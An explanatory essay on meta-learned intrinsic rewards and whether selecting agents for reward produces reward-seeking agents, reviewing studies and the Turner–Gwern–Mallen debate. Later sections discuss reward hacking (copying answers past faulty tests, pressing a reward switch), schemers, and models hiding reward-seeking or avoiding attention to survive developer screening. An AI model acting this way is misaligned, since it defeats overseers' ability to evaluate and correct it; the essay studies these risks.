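In a second experiment the food was in two boxes, and the agent had to eat on the step right after opening one, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best inner reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box had just opened and −0.05 otherwise. Agents given this reward therefore practised opening boxes for half their lives with no benefit to their fitness, and ate at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents that learned from a fitness-based reward began to learn about boxes only then.

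### Why an agent's limits matter

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a well-designed inner reward helps because it can make up for an agent's computational limits. In Catch, for example, a learner with a discount factor of zero learns only the last move from the designer's reward. It would learn the whole game from an inner reward that adds 0.1 for each move towards the pellet's column and subtracts 0.1 for each move away. A learner with a discount factor of 0.9 can learn the same play without this inner reward, though it may need more games.

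A follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, contains a more extreme case. A simulated bird searches three corridors for a worm, which it can see only when it reaches the end of the right corridor. Once the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. At every step the bird plans with a learned model that treats the bird's current observation as a full description of the world. The model therefore predicts food where the bird has found it before, regardless of which corridors the bird has just checked.

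The experimenters let the inner reward include a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. An action repeated immediately earns 0, and one last taken ten steps ago earns 0.9.

| Inner reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating (weight 0.147) and the bonus (weight 0.989) | 408.7 |

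The designer's reward was much worse than no reward. The best inner reward gave the bonus almost seven times the weight of eating, which kept the bird searching throughout its life. A bird that could remember which corridors it had checked and plan with that memory would not need the bonus.

Singh and colleagues argue that the designer's reward would be enough for an agent with unlimited time, an unchanging environment, adequate senses and a learning algorithm that reaches the best policy. The gap between the best inner reward and the designer's reward therefore shrinks as an agent's limits disappear. But total fitness includes the time spent learning, so slower learning still lowers it, though by less in a longer life. If the designer's reward takes 10,000 steps longer to learn from, this is half of a life of 20,000 steps but only 1% of a life of a million.

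Such limits also explain why potential-based shaping, a well-known safe way of adding rewards, may not help. It gives each state s a value Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged. But when γ is zero, the added term doesn't depend on the agent's move, so the short-sighted Catch learner could not learn anything from it. An agent that can't reach the best policy for the designer's reward may need an inner reward with a different best policy.

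Teams can have a similar problem. In *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014) learned a separate reward for each member of a team, which can lead to better results than giving every member the team's reward.

### Learning the reward with meta-gradients

Trying thousands of reward functions is possible only in tiny worlds. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, instead calculated how an agent's fitness changes with its reward function. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, used gradients to adjust the reward during the agent's life, but their method worked only for agents that plan by looking ahead.

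Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the approach to agents that learn by policy gradient. Their method, LIRPG, uses a second network to give an inner reward for each state and action. The agent updates its policy to increase the designer's reward plus λ times the inner reward. The outer optimiser then differentiates the designer's reward alone through that one update and uses the gradient to adjust the reward network. To save experience, it evaluates the updated policy on the same episode, with a correction for the change in policy.

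If the inner discount is zero, the derivative of the outer objective J with respect to the inner reward for action a is

αλ [∇ log π(a | s) · ∇J(θ′)].

The inner reward for an action therefore rises if making that action more likely would increase the designer's reward. If the discount factor is above zero, it also rises when making earlier actions more likely would increase the designer's reward.

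LIRPG improved on A2C, the actor-critic method it was built on, in all 15 Atari games tested. The gains ranged from 2% to 189% on a scale based on human scores. But Zheng and colleagues reported LIRPG's best result from up to 24 settings for each game, while A2C kept its standard settings, so this tuning may account for some of the smaller gains.

A second test used five simulated walking and running tasks in which the designer's reward arrived only as a sum every 20 steps. Here LIRPG used the same settings throughout, and did better than the standard method, PPO, on four tasks and worse on the fifth. Zheng and colleagues also trained agents on the inner reward alone. On three tasks these agents did about as well as those trained on both rewards, on one they did worse, and on another better. The designer's reward influenced their policy updates only by training the reward network.

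### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

LIRPG looks one update ahead within a single lifetime. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) instead trained a reward network over many lifetimes. Every agent began with random weights and learned only from the inner reward, so the reward network alone carried knowledge from one lifetime to the next. The network had a memory of the agent's whole life so far, including the designer's rewards.

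Its outer objective was the designer's reward over the whole lifetime. A lifetime could contain thousands of updates, too many to differentiate through, so the team differentiated through a short window of updates and trained a second network to predict the reward from the rest of the lifetime. This meant that actions inside the window could get credit for reward in much later episodes. The meta-gradient still left out how updates inside the window affected actions taken after the window.

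The team tested the method in four small grid worlds:

| World | What the agent faces | What the inner reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | A hidden goal, in one place for 200 episodes | Visiting new places until it finds the goal, then returning there |
| Random ABC | Three objects whose values stay fixed for a lifetime | Trying A and C, then returning to the better one, and avoiding B |
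| Key-Box | Three boxes with such values, and a key that opens them | Fetching the key first, then exploring the boxes |
| Non-stationary ABC | Objects A and C, whose values swap every 250 episodes | Choosing the better object, but less firmly just before a swap |

Random ABC shows why exploring early in life is worthwhile. A can be worth anything from −1 to 1, C anything from 0 to 0.5, and B at most 0. An agent that always chose C would average 0.25 per episode, while one that knew both values and chose the better would average about 0.40. On average, trying A once gives 0.25 less reward than choosing C, and the agent makes up that loss within two further episodes.

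In one lifetime that the team examined, the designer's reward was 0.2 for A and 0.1 for C. The inner reward first encouraged the agent to visit A, then favoured C in the second episode and A again from the third. It thus departed from the designer's reward for long enough for the agent to gather information.

In Non-stationary ABC, the inner reward became negative a few episodes before each swap, even though the agent was still choosing the best object. This made the agent's choices more varied and helped it adapt after the swap.

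Agents did worse in every world except Empty Rooms when the team trained the reward network with an outer objective that covered single episodes instead of lifetimes. A first visit to a bad object lowers that episode's score, so training on single episodes does not favour a network that encourages such visits. Removing the network's memory also lowered performance.

Agents with the learned reward learned faster than agents trained on the designer's reward, with or without standard exploration bonuses. This comparison was uneven, because only the learned reward contained knowledge from earlier lifetimes. RL² and MAML also had this advantage, and RL² did better than the learned reward while MAML did worse. But when the team reversed the effects of the movement actions, the policies from RL² and MAML did badly, while new agents could still learn from the learned reward, because it depended on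 where the agent went. The learned reward also worked for agents that used Q-learning, although the team had developed it with actor-critic agents.

### Correcting a designer's hints

A designer may already have ideas about what to reward. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, use an outer optimiser to decide how far an agent should follow them. Their method, BARFI, builds the inner reward from the designer's main reward r and an extra reward h that serves as a hint:

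inner reward = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · r + φ₃(s) · h.

The main reward is the only reward in the outer objective, so the outer optimiser can reduce the weight of a bad hint or make it negative. The objective also penalises a high inner discount factor. This penalty favours inner rewards that quickly show the agent whether a move was good.

BARFI avoids differentiating through a long series of updates by assuming that inner training has converged. At that point the average update g is zero, and a small change in φ must shift the weights θ so that g stays at zero. This gives

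dθ/dφ = −(∂g/∂θ)⁻¹ · ∂g/∂φ.

The memory this method needs doesn't grow with the number of updates. But an inner reward is evaluated only by the final policy it produces, so the reward an agent earns while learning doesn't count.

In one test, an agent received a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and a hint of 50 each time it entered the centre of a grid. Adding the two can lead an agent to circle around the centre. BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre. Gupta and colleagues also tested good and bad hints for balancing a pole (CartPole) and driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar). The partly useful hint for the car rewarded speed.

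| Inner reward | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward plus hint | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Potential-based shaping | 9.0 | 500.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

BARFI was the only method that did well in all four cases. Potential-based shaping failed with good hints because its guarantee doesn't cover hints that depend on the agent's action, as these did. If the agent makes two correct moves in a row and each hint is worth 1, the added term is γ − 1, a small penalty. The comparison shows that BARFI can ignore a bad hint, but we can't tell how much it gains from a good one because no agents were trained on the main reward alone.

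### Learning rewards without meta-gradients

An outer optimiser can also treat the agent's updates as a black box. In *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024) train the reward network by ordinary reinforcement learning. The network's actions are the rewards it gives the agent, and it receives outer reward when the agent does well. This method needs no second derivatives and works with any inner algorithm, though its learning signal may be noisier than a meta-gradient. Pappalardo and colleagues did not measure the difference.

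They tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a position, close a door or press a button. Each new agent had only 4,000 steps to learn. Agents trained with the learned reward succeeded more often than agents trained with a detailed reward that people had designed. The network's inputs were the arm's observations and actions and a sparse signal of success or failure. It did not receive the detailed reward as input, although that reward had been part of the outer objective during meta-training. The learned reward worked for new positions of the door or button, but much less well for new kinds of task.

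*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) uses no central outer optimiser. Its simulated agents learn from reward functions they inherit from their parents, and births and deaths determine which reward functions spread.

### From the inner reward to the agent's goal

An outer optimiser that selects for one reward can therefore give agents a different one to learn from. Suppose the agent in the world of food and water, which was selected for eating, came to pursue its inner reward as a goal. It would then also value not being thirsty, even if drinking no longer helped it to eat.

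But an agent need not pursue its inner reward either. Much of this literature uses "goal" and "reward" as synonyms, as when Sorg and colleagues write of "internal agent goals (rewards)", but how well "goal" fits depends on the kind of agent. The bird in the corridors uses its reward function whenever it plans, so changing that function would change its behaviour at the next step, without any learning. For a planner like this, the inner reward is a goal in a fairly literal sense.

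A policy-gradient agent doesn't use its reward function to choose actions. Zheng, Oh and Singh write that intrinsic rewards "serve only to influence the change in policy parameters". A reward for visiting new places may teach the agent to visit them without making it want the reward.

A learned inner reward also complicates the switch test, because "reward" can now mean two things. If a Catch player learned from a reward for approaching pellets, it might pursue pellets, the inner reward or the designer's reward. An experimenter would have to distinguish between these three goals. None of the studies above did this, and their agents mostly had no way to get reward except through the task.

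The experiments over many lifetimes show that an outer optimiser can produce exploration that increases later reward without making the agent keep track of reward. The reward network stored information about the reward each object had given, while the policy received only the current state. Yet RL², whose agents remember their past rewards, scored higher in the same worlds. An outer optimiser that could use either arrangement might therefore favour agents that track reward themselves, which would make them reward-sensitive but not necessarily reward-seeking.

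## Does selecting for reward produce agents that pursue it?

Selecting for reward can produce agents that pursue it, but the selection is not enough on its own. The argument that an outer optimiser favours reward-seeking agents needs five premises:

1. The outer optimiser scores agents by the reward they earn later.
2. It can change what an agent pursues, and not only how fast the agent learns.
3. What earns reward varies between tasks, and the agent can observe or infer it.
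4. An agent that pursues reward then earns more than one that pursues any fixed correlate of reward, meaning something that usually comes with it.
5. Training finds such an agent, and the agent keeps the goal outside training.

If any of these fails, an outer optimiser could select for reward throughout training and still produce agents that pursue something else.

### What the outer optimiser scores

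An outer loop can select for reward from later episodes, but the first premise fails for several methods. TTT-E2E's outer objective is a prediction loss, and RAPO's is a critic's estimate. Many methods that do score reward measure it after only one or a few updates, so a trait that raises reward later gets no credit.

Engineers who keep the best of several training runs also act as an outer loop. *Non-myopia stories*, an essay on why an agent might come to care about more than its present episode, leaves open whether this selection is strong enough to matter. Choosing the best of 64 runs provides at most six bits of information, or six yes-or-no answers. That is far too little to build a goal from nothing, but it could be enough to pick out a goal that a few of the runs have already acquired. Alex Turner, who has argued since 2022 that trained agents mostly don't pursue reward, thinks selection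 by engineers is probably too weak to produce agents that do.

### What the outer optimiser can change

Starting weights and learned reward functions can encode preferences, but a learning rate can't, and a discount factor affects only how much later reward counts. Memory-based meta-learning gives the outer optimiser the most control. Hoppmann and Scholz describe MAML and memory-based methods such as RL² in one scheme, in which a shared variable stores what the tasks have in common and the agent then adapts to a single task. In MAML, that variable is the starting weights, which the inner updates then change. In RL², it amounts to all the weights of the finished network, since adapting changes only the activations.

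An outer optimiser that can change what an agent pursues won't necessarily make it pursue reward. Work on optimal rewards showed that an agent with a short life or a poor memory can earn more of the designer's reward by learning from a different one. Zheng and colleagues learned their inner rewards partly because people struggle to design rewards that suit how a particular agent learns in a particular environment. An outer optimiser with full control might therefore make an agent like new places or dislike thirst. But an agent with a good memory and enough time would have less need of such a substitute. It could visit new places because doing so leads to reward, without valuing them for themselves.

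### A bandit whose arms swap

On *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum page about which reinforcement-learning agents treat reward as their goal, the writer Gwern illustrates the third premise with a simple two-armed bandit game. One arm gives a reward of 1, the other gives 0, and the rewards swap from time to time.

Suppose a small network without any inputs learns by policy gradient on a two-armed bandit while the left arm gives reward. It learns to pull left, and if training stops and the reward moves to the right arm, it keeps pulling left indefinitely. Now suppose a network with memory trains in the same way through many such swaps, with its past rewards as an input. After a new swap, it pulls the wrong arm a few times and then switches, even though its weights are frozen.

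If the arms swap every 100 pulls, the scores are easy to work out.

| Agent | Does it respond to reward? | Share of pulls that pay |
|---|---|---|
| Always pulls left | No | 50% |
| Changes arms after five failures | Yes | 95% |
| Changes arms after one failure | Yes | 99% |
| Starts on the paying arm and changes every 100 pulls | No | 100% |

The agent that changes after five failures is sensitive to reward, and earns almost twice as much as a fixed choice as a result. But the best agent ignores reward and counts its pulls. An agent needs to observe reward only if it can't predict the swaps another way. If the swaps came at random, the counting agent would fall to about 50% and the two reward-sensitive agents would keep most of their lead.

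Waiting for five failures can make sense because payouts are random. Suppose the better arm pays 60% of the time, the other never pays, and there is a 1% chance of a swap before each pull. If an arm pays and then fails four times in a row, there is about a 40% chance that the arms have swapped. A fifth failure raises that to about 62%, so an agent that tracked the probability would change arms then.

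A single rule has the same effect, which is to change arms if the last five pulls gave no reward and otherwise repeat the last choice. Gwern suggests that a short rule like this could replace the network once training has solved the game. The rule contains no estimate of reward and no plan for getting it. We couldn't tell from the scores alone whether an agent calculates probabilities to get more reward or just follows the rule. The bandit game also can't show whether either kind of agent seeks reward, because it has no task apart from the reward, so the agent never has to choose between the task and the reward.

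### Agents that adapt through memory

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) tested memory-based agents on ordinary bandits, where each arm has a fixed but unknown chance of giving a reward of 1. At every step, the network receives its current observation, its last action, the resulting reward and a marker for the end of an episode. Each score in the table is the average total reward over 1,000 new problems. The Gittins index, a 1979 method that is optimal under certain conditions, calculates a value for each arm from its results so far.

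| Problem | Random choice | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained similar agents on 20,000 two-armed bandits and then froze their weights. The agents beat two standard methods on new bandits, although these results come from the best five of 100 training settings. When Wang and colleagues removed past reward from the inputs and kept everything else, the agents did no better than chance, which is clear evidence that such agents depend on observing reward.

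It is harder to establish what they do with it. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents, which choose the actions with the highest expected reward given the range of possible tasks and everything observed so far. For a bandit with two arms that pay 0 or 1, a Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only four numbers, the counts of successes and failures for each arm. On four bandit tasks and ten prediction tasks, the trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents.

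Mikulik and colleagues also compared the trained agent's memory with the optimal agent's. They trained a second network to translate the optimal agent's memory into the trained agent's, and checked whether the translated memory led to similar outputs. They did the same in reverse, and concluded that the two agents perform similar computations. However, the memories alone often matched no better for trained networks than for untrained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect this is because even an untrained network with memory retains much of its history.

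An agent that is Bayes-optimal on bandits may not have a general aim of earning reward. Its network may contain only a mapping from four counts to a choice of arm, fitted to many training examples. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe this possibility in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, where they say that memory-based training turns a hard inference problem into regression, the fitting of a function to data. The resulting agents behave as if they had a probabilistic model of their task. Their behaviour on the training tasks doesn't show whether they would pursue reward when given a different kind of choice.

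Memory doesn't guarantee that what earns reward will vary, either. Duan and colleagues also trained agents to find a target in a maze, where the layout and the target's position changed between lifetimes but not within one. Reaching the target always earned a reward of 1, so an agent could do perfectly well by pursuing the target. RL² therefore satisfies the third premise on bandits but not in the maze.

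### Agents that adapt through their weights

A network without memory can also change arms if it keeps training. Suppose a single weight w gives the probability of pulling left as 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), with a learning rate of 1. The rewards are 1 and −1, because a reward of 0 would cause no update. If w starts at 1, the agent pulls left 73% of the time. If left now gives −1, four left pulls lower this to 38%, and the agent favours the right arm.

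The same agent changes much more slowly after a long run of wins. A hundred winning pulls on the left raise w to about 4.6 and the probability of pulling left to about 99%. Reversing the preference would then take about a hundred failed pulls, although an occasional lucky pull on the right would shorten this. MAML avoids this problem by returning to its starting weights before each new task, and the outer optimiser can choose starting weights from which a few updates are enough. Gwern speculates that a large network trained through enough swaps might settle at weights where a fixed number of updates always flips its choice.

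The MAML-like agent and an agent with memory can look the same from outside, because reward causes both to change arms after a few failures. But once training ends and the weights are frozen, the MAML-like agent would keep pulling the same arm, while the agent with memory would still respond to reward. A trained goal of earning reward could therefore guide the later choices of an agent with memory more directly.

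Brains seem to use both arrangements. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment on reversal learning, in which the rewarded option changes much as it does in Gwern's bandit. Learning across sessions depended on changes to the connections between neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while learning within a session depended on the activity of those neurons.

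### Does pursuing reward earn more?

Turner's main objection to the fourth premise is that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever accompanies it. Suppose an agent receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Training that favours getting reward then also favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects, because agents that pursued any of the three would get the same score.

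Varied tasks break some of these links. If the goal is red in half the tasks and blue in the rest, an agent that pursues red objects fails half the time. But an agent could instead pursue the goal of whichever task it is given. That goal changes with the task, as reward does, and pursuing it earns as much as pursuing reward would, provided that doing the task is always rewarded. Turner accepts that a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might reinforce thoughts about reward more consistently than habits that suit only one task. But he adds that this training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

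Pursuing reward earns an agent more than doing its tasks properly only where training rewards something other than doing them properly. Suppose that in one programming task in fifty, a faulty test rejects correct programs but accepts a copied answer. An agent that always does the task properly earns 98% of the available reward, and a reward-seeking agent can earn all of it. An agent that does its tasks properly but has learned to copy answers when it recognises this kind of test can also earn all of it. The reward-seeking agent would earn more than both only if the faults varied so much that no set of habits could cover them.

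Gwern's argument that selection favours reward-seeking agents is based on planning. An agent that can predict the consequences of its actions doesn't have to lose reward before it changes its behaviour. For example, if someone moves your cheese and tells you where it is, you can go straight there, whereas a mouse has to find the old place empty first. Gwern argues that an outer optimiser will therefore favour agents that have learned to plan over agents that repeat what worked before, even if the outer optimiser is a simple policy gradient that does no planning. He also expects that if an input showed which arm would give reward, an agent with memory would learn to use it and could change arms without failing first.

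This kind of planning can happen inside a network with fixed weights. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes a memory-based agent that adjusts its policy by changing its activations, using imagined experience from a learned model of its environment.

A commenter on *Non-myopia stories* put three conditions to Gwern under which choosing actions by their predicted results would be the best policy. The discussion concerned the stamp-collecting agents whose outer loop copies the most successful:

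1. The agent's model of consequences is so accurate that choosing the highest-rated action doesn't mostly pick out the model's mistakes.
2. Nothing in the environment exploits the errors in the agent's estimates.
3. No policy that is easier to find gets better results with the same computation, without choosing actions by their consequences.

The commenter doubted that all three would hold outside very simple problems, and noted that strong Go programs misjudge some positions. On this view, the outer loop would produce agents that repeat actions that led to stamps in the past, without choosing those actions because they were likely to bring more stamps.

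Gwern replied that the first condition matters little when an agent has only a few options, as in a maze with one turning, and that overestimates can even help by encouraging exploration. He thinks the second applies at least as much to agents that don't plan, since opponents can exploit their habits too. On the third, he said he had assumed a task where planning is useful, and that Go programs that plan outperform every program he knows of that doesn't.

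Gwern's reply makes it plausible that an outer optimiser would favour planning in some environments, but it doesn't show what the agents would plan for. A stamp collector that planned for stamps would get the same score as one that planned for reward, if each stamp always brought the same reward. Planning increases the advantage of a flexible goal over a fixed habit, but "do the present task" is also a flexible goal.

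Researchers also disagree about when a planner pursues reward. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through possible continuations and at each point follows the move with the highest sum of its estimated chance of winning and an exploration bonus. For this reason, one contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* says that AlphaGo optimises reward, as does a program that generates several answers and returns the one with the highest reward score. Turner reserves the description for systems that get most of their power from explicit search with an explicit reward criterion, and doesn't think AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, qualifies as a whole. His original argument was about policy-gradient agents without such a search, but Gwern argues that a network in that setting could learn to plan for itself.

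### Would training find such an agent?

Even if a reward-seeking agent would get the highest score, training might not find it. For example, Duan and colleagues found that RL² scored about 5% below the Gittins index on the bandit with 50 arms and 500 pulls. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found.

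Turner argues that training may not find reward-seeking because a policy gradient strengthens the computations that helped produce the rewarded behaviour. Suppose an agent receives reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While it does so, its network is probably processing the positions of the rubbish and the bin, so the updates strengthen those computations. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if they are already helping to produce the behaviour, and the agent may not have them to begin with. Similarly, an agent in a room with blue walls could have learned to clear up to keep the walls blue, but there is no reason to expect it to start with that thought.

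In 2025 Turner conceded that this argument is weaker for language models. They learn from a huge body of text before reinforcement learning, and he had not appreciated that this could let them think about reward early on. Training on human feedback might then strengthen such thoughts. He maintains that experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

The concession matters for the fifth premise because it means reinforcement learning doesn't have to create the concept of reward. A small agent that plays Catch has no such concept, so an outer optimiser would have to build it through many small changes that each improved the score. In a language model, training might only have to connect an existing concept to the model's choices. But the model also starts with concepts of helping people and doing tasks well, which training could strengthen instead.

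### What evolution produced

Both sides appeal to evolution, which resembles an outer optimiser, with a human life as the inner learner's lifetime. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of an individual's genes it and its relatives pass on. People generally don't try to maximise this. Turner concludes that selecting agents for something doesn't reliably produce agents that pursue it.

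Gwern draws a different conclusion from the comparison, that a simple outer process can produce goal-directed agents. Evolution has no model of the world and makes no plans, yet it produced people who can model the world and plan, for example when they want to win a game of Go. The two claims are compatible, since people plan, but mostly for food, friends and other things that used to correlate with genetic fitness. The example therefore supports the fourth premise's claim about planning but counts against its claim about what the planning is for.

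The comparison is imperfect because for most of human history people had not heard of genetic fitness and so could not have adopted it as a goal, whereas a present-day language model has been trained on a lot of text about reward. Genetic fitness also becomes apparent over generations, while an agent like those in RL² receives its reward at every step.

People are a second test case, because human brains have their own reward signals. Turner thinks that most people who weren't very hungry would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. In such cases people behave rather like reward-seeking agents, and he accepts that they value such rewards to some degree. But he expects reward to be a secondary motive in intelligent agents, because they will already have learned to value other things.

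A contributor to *When is reward ever the optimization target* who has worked in neuroscience argues that humans do pursue reward, but badly. People often say they would refuse to enter a machine that would give them a lifetime of perfect experiences. The contributor thinks they refuse because the thought of abandoning their families feels so bad that it outweighs everything else in their rough estimate of future reward. On this view, more capable agents would make better estimates and so pursue reward more consistently. The theory is hard to test because it can explain both entering the machine and refusing to. The contributor says they know of no research that addresses the question directly.

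### Many motives with the same score

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has developed a more general account of what selection favours, in essays from 2025 and 2026. His behavioural selection model starts from the patterns of thought that might control an AI system's behaviour. For each pattern, it asks how far the actions the pattern leads to in training would cause that same pattern to control the system in deployment, when people use it for real work. Mallen calls a pattern fit if its actions have this effect, and describes three kinds that could all be close to maximally fit:

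- **Fitness-seekers** pursue selection itself, or something that leads very directly to it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** pursue selection as a means to a long-term goal of their own, such as power.
- **Kludges** are mixtures of narrower motives and habits that together produce the behaviour that training selects.

All three behave in nearly the same way during training, so which one emerges must depend on something other than the score, such as how easily a network can represent each motive. Fitness-seekers and schemers may have an advantage because each has one goal that applies to every task, so every task can reinforce it. But schemers also need to keep working out that selection serves their long-term goal. Training never uses the part of this reasoning that would make them stop seeking selection, so that part may disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

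This account gives a reason why training might favour a single general goal over a collection of habits, which supports the argument that training produces reward-seekers. But it also weakens that argument, because reward is only one of the goals that training could favour for this reason. Mallen describes at least three types of fitness-seeker. One seeks reward on the whole episode, another seeks the return that follows each action, and a third seeks influence over the system's behaviour in deployment, even when that reduces its reward.

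These goals can lead to different choices. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 1.5 two steps later, with a discount factor of 0.5. The later reward gives the higher total for the episode, but the return from choosing it is only 0.375, so a policy gradient reinforces choosing the immediate reward. It therefore favours an agent that seeks return on each action over one that seeks total reward. If there is no discounting and a single reward arrives at the end of the episode, as is common for language models, both agents behave identically.

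The update rule can also weaken the link between reward and selection. PPO and similar methods limit how far one update can change the policy, so beyond some point a higher return brings no further reinforcement. An agent that took large risks for a very high return would therefore gain less influence over later behaviour than its average reward suggests.

Developers can also change which motives are fit. In inoculation prompting, they instruct a model during training to exploit faults in its tests. An agent that follows instructions then gets as much reward from the faulty tests as one that pursues reward, which removes much of the advantage that the fourth premise relies on. Mallen thinks this can help make well-behaved motives close to maximally fit.

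If developers test each model, discard those that visibly pursue reward, and train again, they create an outer loop whose score includes passing the tests. This loop favours models that do not seek reward, but it equally favours models that hide their reward-seeking and models that seek influence and therefore avoid attention. Mallen considers these harder to remove than an ordinary reward-seeker.

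### Would the goal last outside training?

Turner argues that a reflective agent with other goals would avoid becoming a reward-seeking one. For example, an agent that cares about clearing up rubbish and understands how its training works can predict that pressing its own reward button would train it to keep pressing the button instead of clearing up. It therefore has a reason to leave the button alone. This reason applies only if the agent acquires another goal before it starts to pursue reward.

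Mallen is also uncertain how an agent that wants only reward on the present episode will behave in deployment, where there may be no reward. It may act as though it could still be in training. Training somewhat favours this, because an agent that wrongly concluded that training was over might stop trying and lose reward. Or its other motives may take over, so that even a weak wish to have power or to be helpful could matter a great deal. Developers may also continue training during deployment, which would keep reward relevant.

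He also doubts that fitness-seeking goals would survive much reflection. Unlike a long-term goal, a goal limited to the present episode gives an agent little reason to preserve it. The idea of reward may also make little sense to an agent considering, for example, what it would do with complete control of its own training. Mallen acknowledges that his selection model leaves out the effects of reflection, which could be the main influence on what AI systems pursue.

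The outer optimiser cannot correct any of this once it has stopped. Gwern illustrates the point with evolution, which does not affect what a person does within a single life and would need a very long time to change what people want.

### Which methods meet the first three premises

Whether a method meets the first three premises depends mostly on its design and training tasks. The last two also depend on the resulting agents. The table applies the first three to the main methods. RL² on bandits meets them most clearly, and it uses no meta-gradient. In most of the other methods, reward reaches the update rule or a reward network but not the policy that chooses actions.

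| Method | 1. Does it score later reward? | 2. Can it change what the agent pursues? | 3. Does the source of reward vary, and can the agent observe or infer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning the discount factor (Atari, 2018) | Yes, one update ahead | Hardly, it changes only how much later reward counts | No, each agent plays one game |
| MAML | Yes, after a few updates | Yes, through the starting weights | It varies, but the policy does not observe reward |
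| LPG and DiscoRL | Yes, mostly over short windows | Indirectly, through the update rule | It varies, but the rule observes reward and the policy does not |
| OPEN | Yes, at the end of a lifetime | Only by making some networks more likely than others | It varies, but neither the optimiser nor the policy observes reward |
| Inner rewards learned over many lifetimes | Yes, over a lifetime | Yes, through the reward network | It varies in some worlds, but the reward network observes it and the policy does not |
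| Population-based training in Krueger's prisoner's dilemma | Yes, at the end of each interval | Yes, by copying weights | No, the payoffs are fixed and the agent observes nothing |
| AMFT | Yes, one update ahead | Weakly, through the balance of imitation and reward | Problems vary, but a correct answer always earns the reward |
| SEAL | Yes, after training on the self-edit | Yes, it trains the model's own weights | Passages vary, but better answers always earn the reward |
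| TTT-E2E | No, it scores predictions | Yes, through the starting weights | No, there is no reward |
| RL² on bandits | Yes, over a lifetime | Yes, through all the weights | Yes, past rewards are an input |
| RL² in the maze | Yes, over a lifetime | Yes, through all the weights | No, reaching the target always earns the reward |

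## How could one tell whether a meta-trained agent pursues reward?

We can tell whether a meta-trained agent pursues reward only in situations where pursuing reward and doing the task lead to different actions. High training scores do not distinguish the two, since both can earn the same reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding training tasks may not help either, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards can also do so on the new tasks.

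### Tests on a small agent

Suppose an agent with memory learns a family of Catch games. In half of the games, which have a blue border, catching the pellet gives a reward of 1 and missing it gives −1. In the other half, which have a red border, the rewards are reversed. The agent sees the border and its past rewards. After training, the experimenter freezes the agent's weights, so that any change in its behaviour comes from what it observes. The experimenter then gives it games with a blue border.

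| Test | Agent that follows the border | Agent that uses reward as evidence about the task | Reward-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging now pays, although the border is blue | Keeps catching | Probably starts dodging | Starts dodging |
| Nothing pays | Keeps catching | Probably keeps catching | Unclear: it may keep catching in case reward returns, or try other moves |
| Catching pays nothing, and a switch pays 1 but makes the agent miss | Catches | Catches, unless it takes pressing the switch to be the task | Presses the switch |

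Moving the reward shows whether an agent responds to reward, but not why. The switch is more informative, but an agent that has always learned its task from reward could reasonably conclude that its new task is to press the switch. The experimenter therefore needs a way to tell the agent its task without using reward. The border does this only if the agent trusts it more than the reward.

The first two tests don't work for agents whose policies do not observe reward, such as those trained with MAML. With frozen weights, such an agent could respond to the switch only if the game displayed how much reward the switch gives and the agent had learned from earlier games what such displays mean.

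None of this shows whether the outer optimiser caused the behaviour. To test that, the experimenter would have to train groups of agents with the same network, tasks and amount of experience. One group would have no outer loop, and the others would have outer horizons of, for example, 1, 10 and 1,000 updates. The experimenter would then compare how often agents with equal scores press the switch in each group, since more capable agents might press it more often for that reason alone.

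| Hypothesis | Prediction for agents with equal scores |
|---|---|
| The outer loop favours reward-seeking | More agents press the switch as the outer horizon grows |
| The outer loop only speeds up learning | Agents learn sooner, but no more of them press the switch |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to produce reward-seeking | Many agents press the switch even without an outer loop |
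| Varied tasks produce reward-seeking | More agents press the switch as the sources of reward become more varied, at any horizon |

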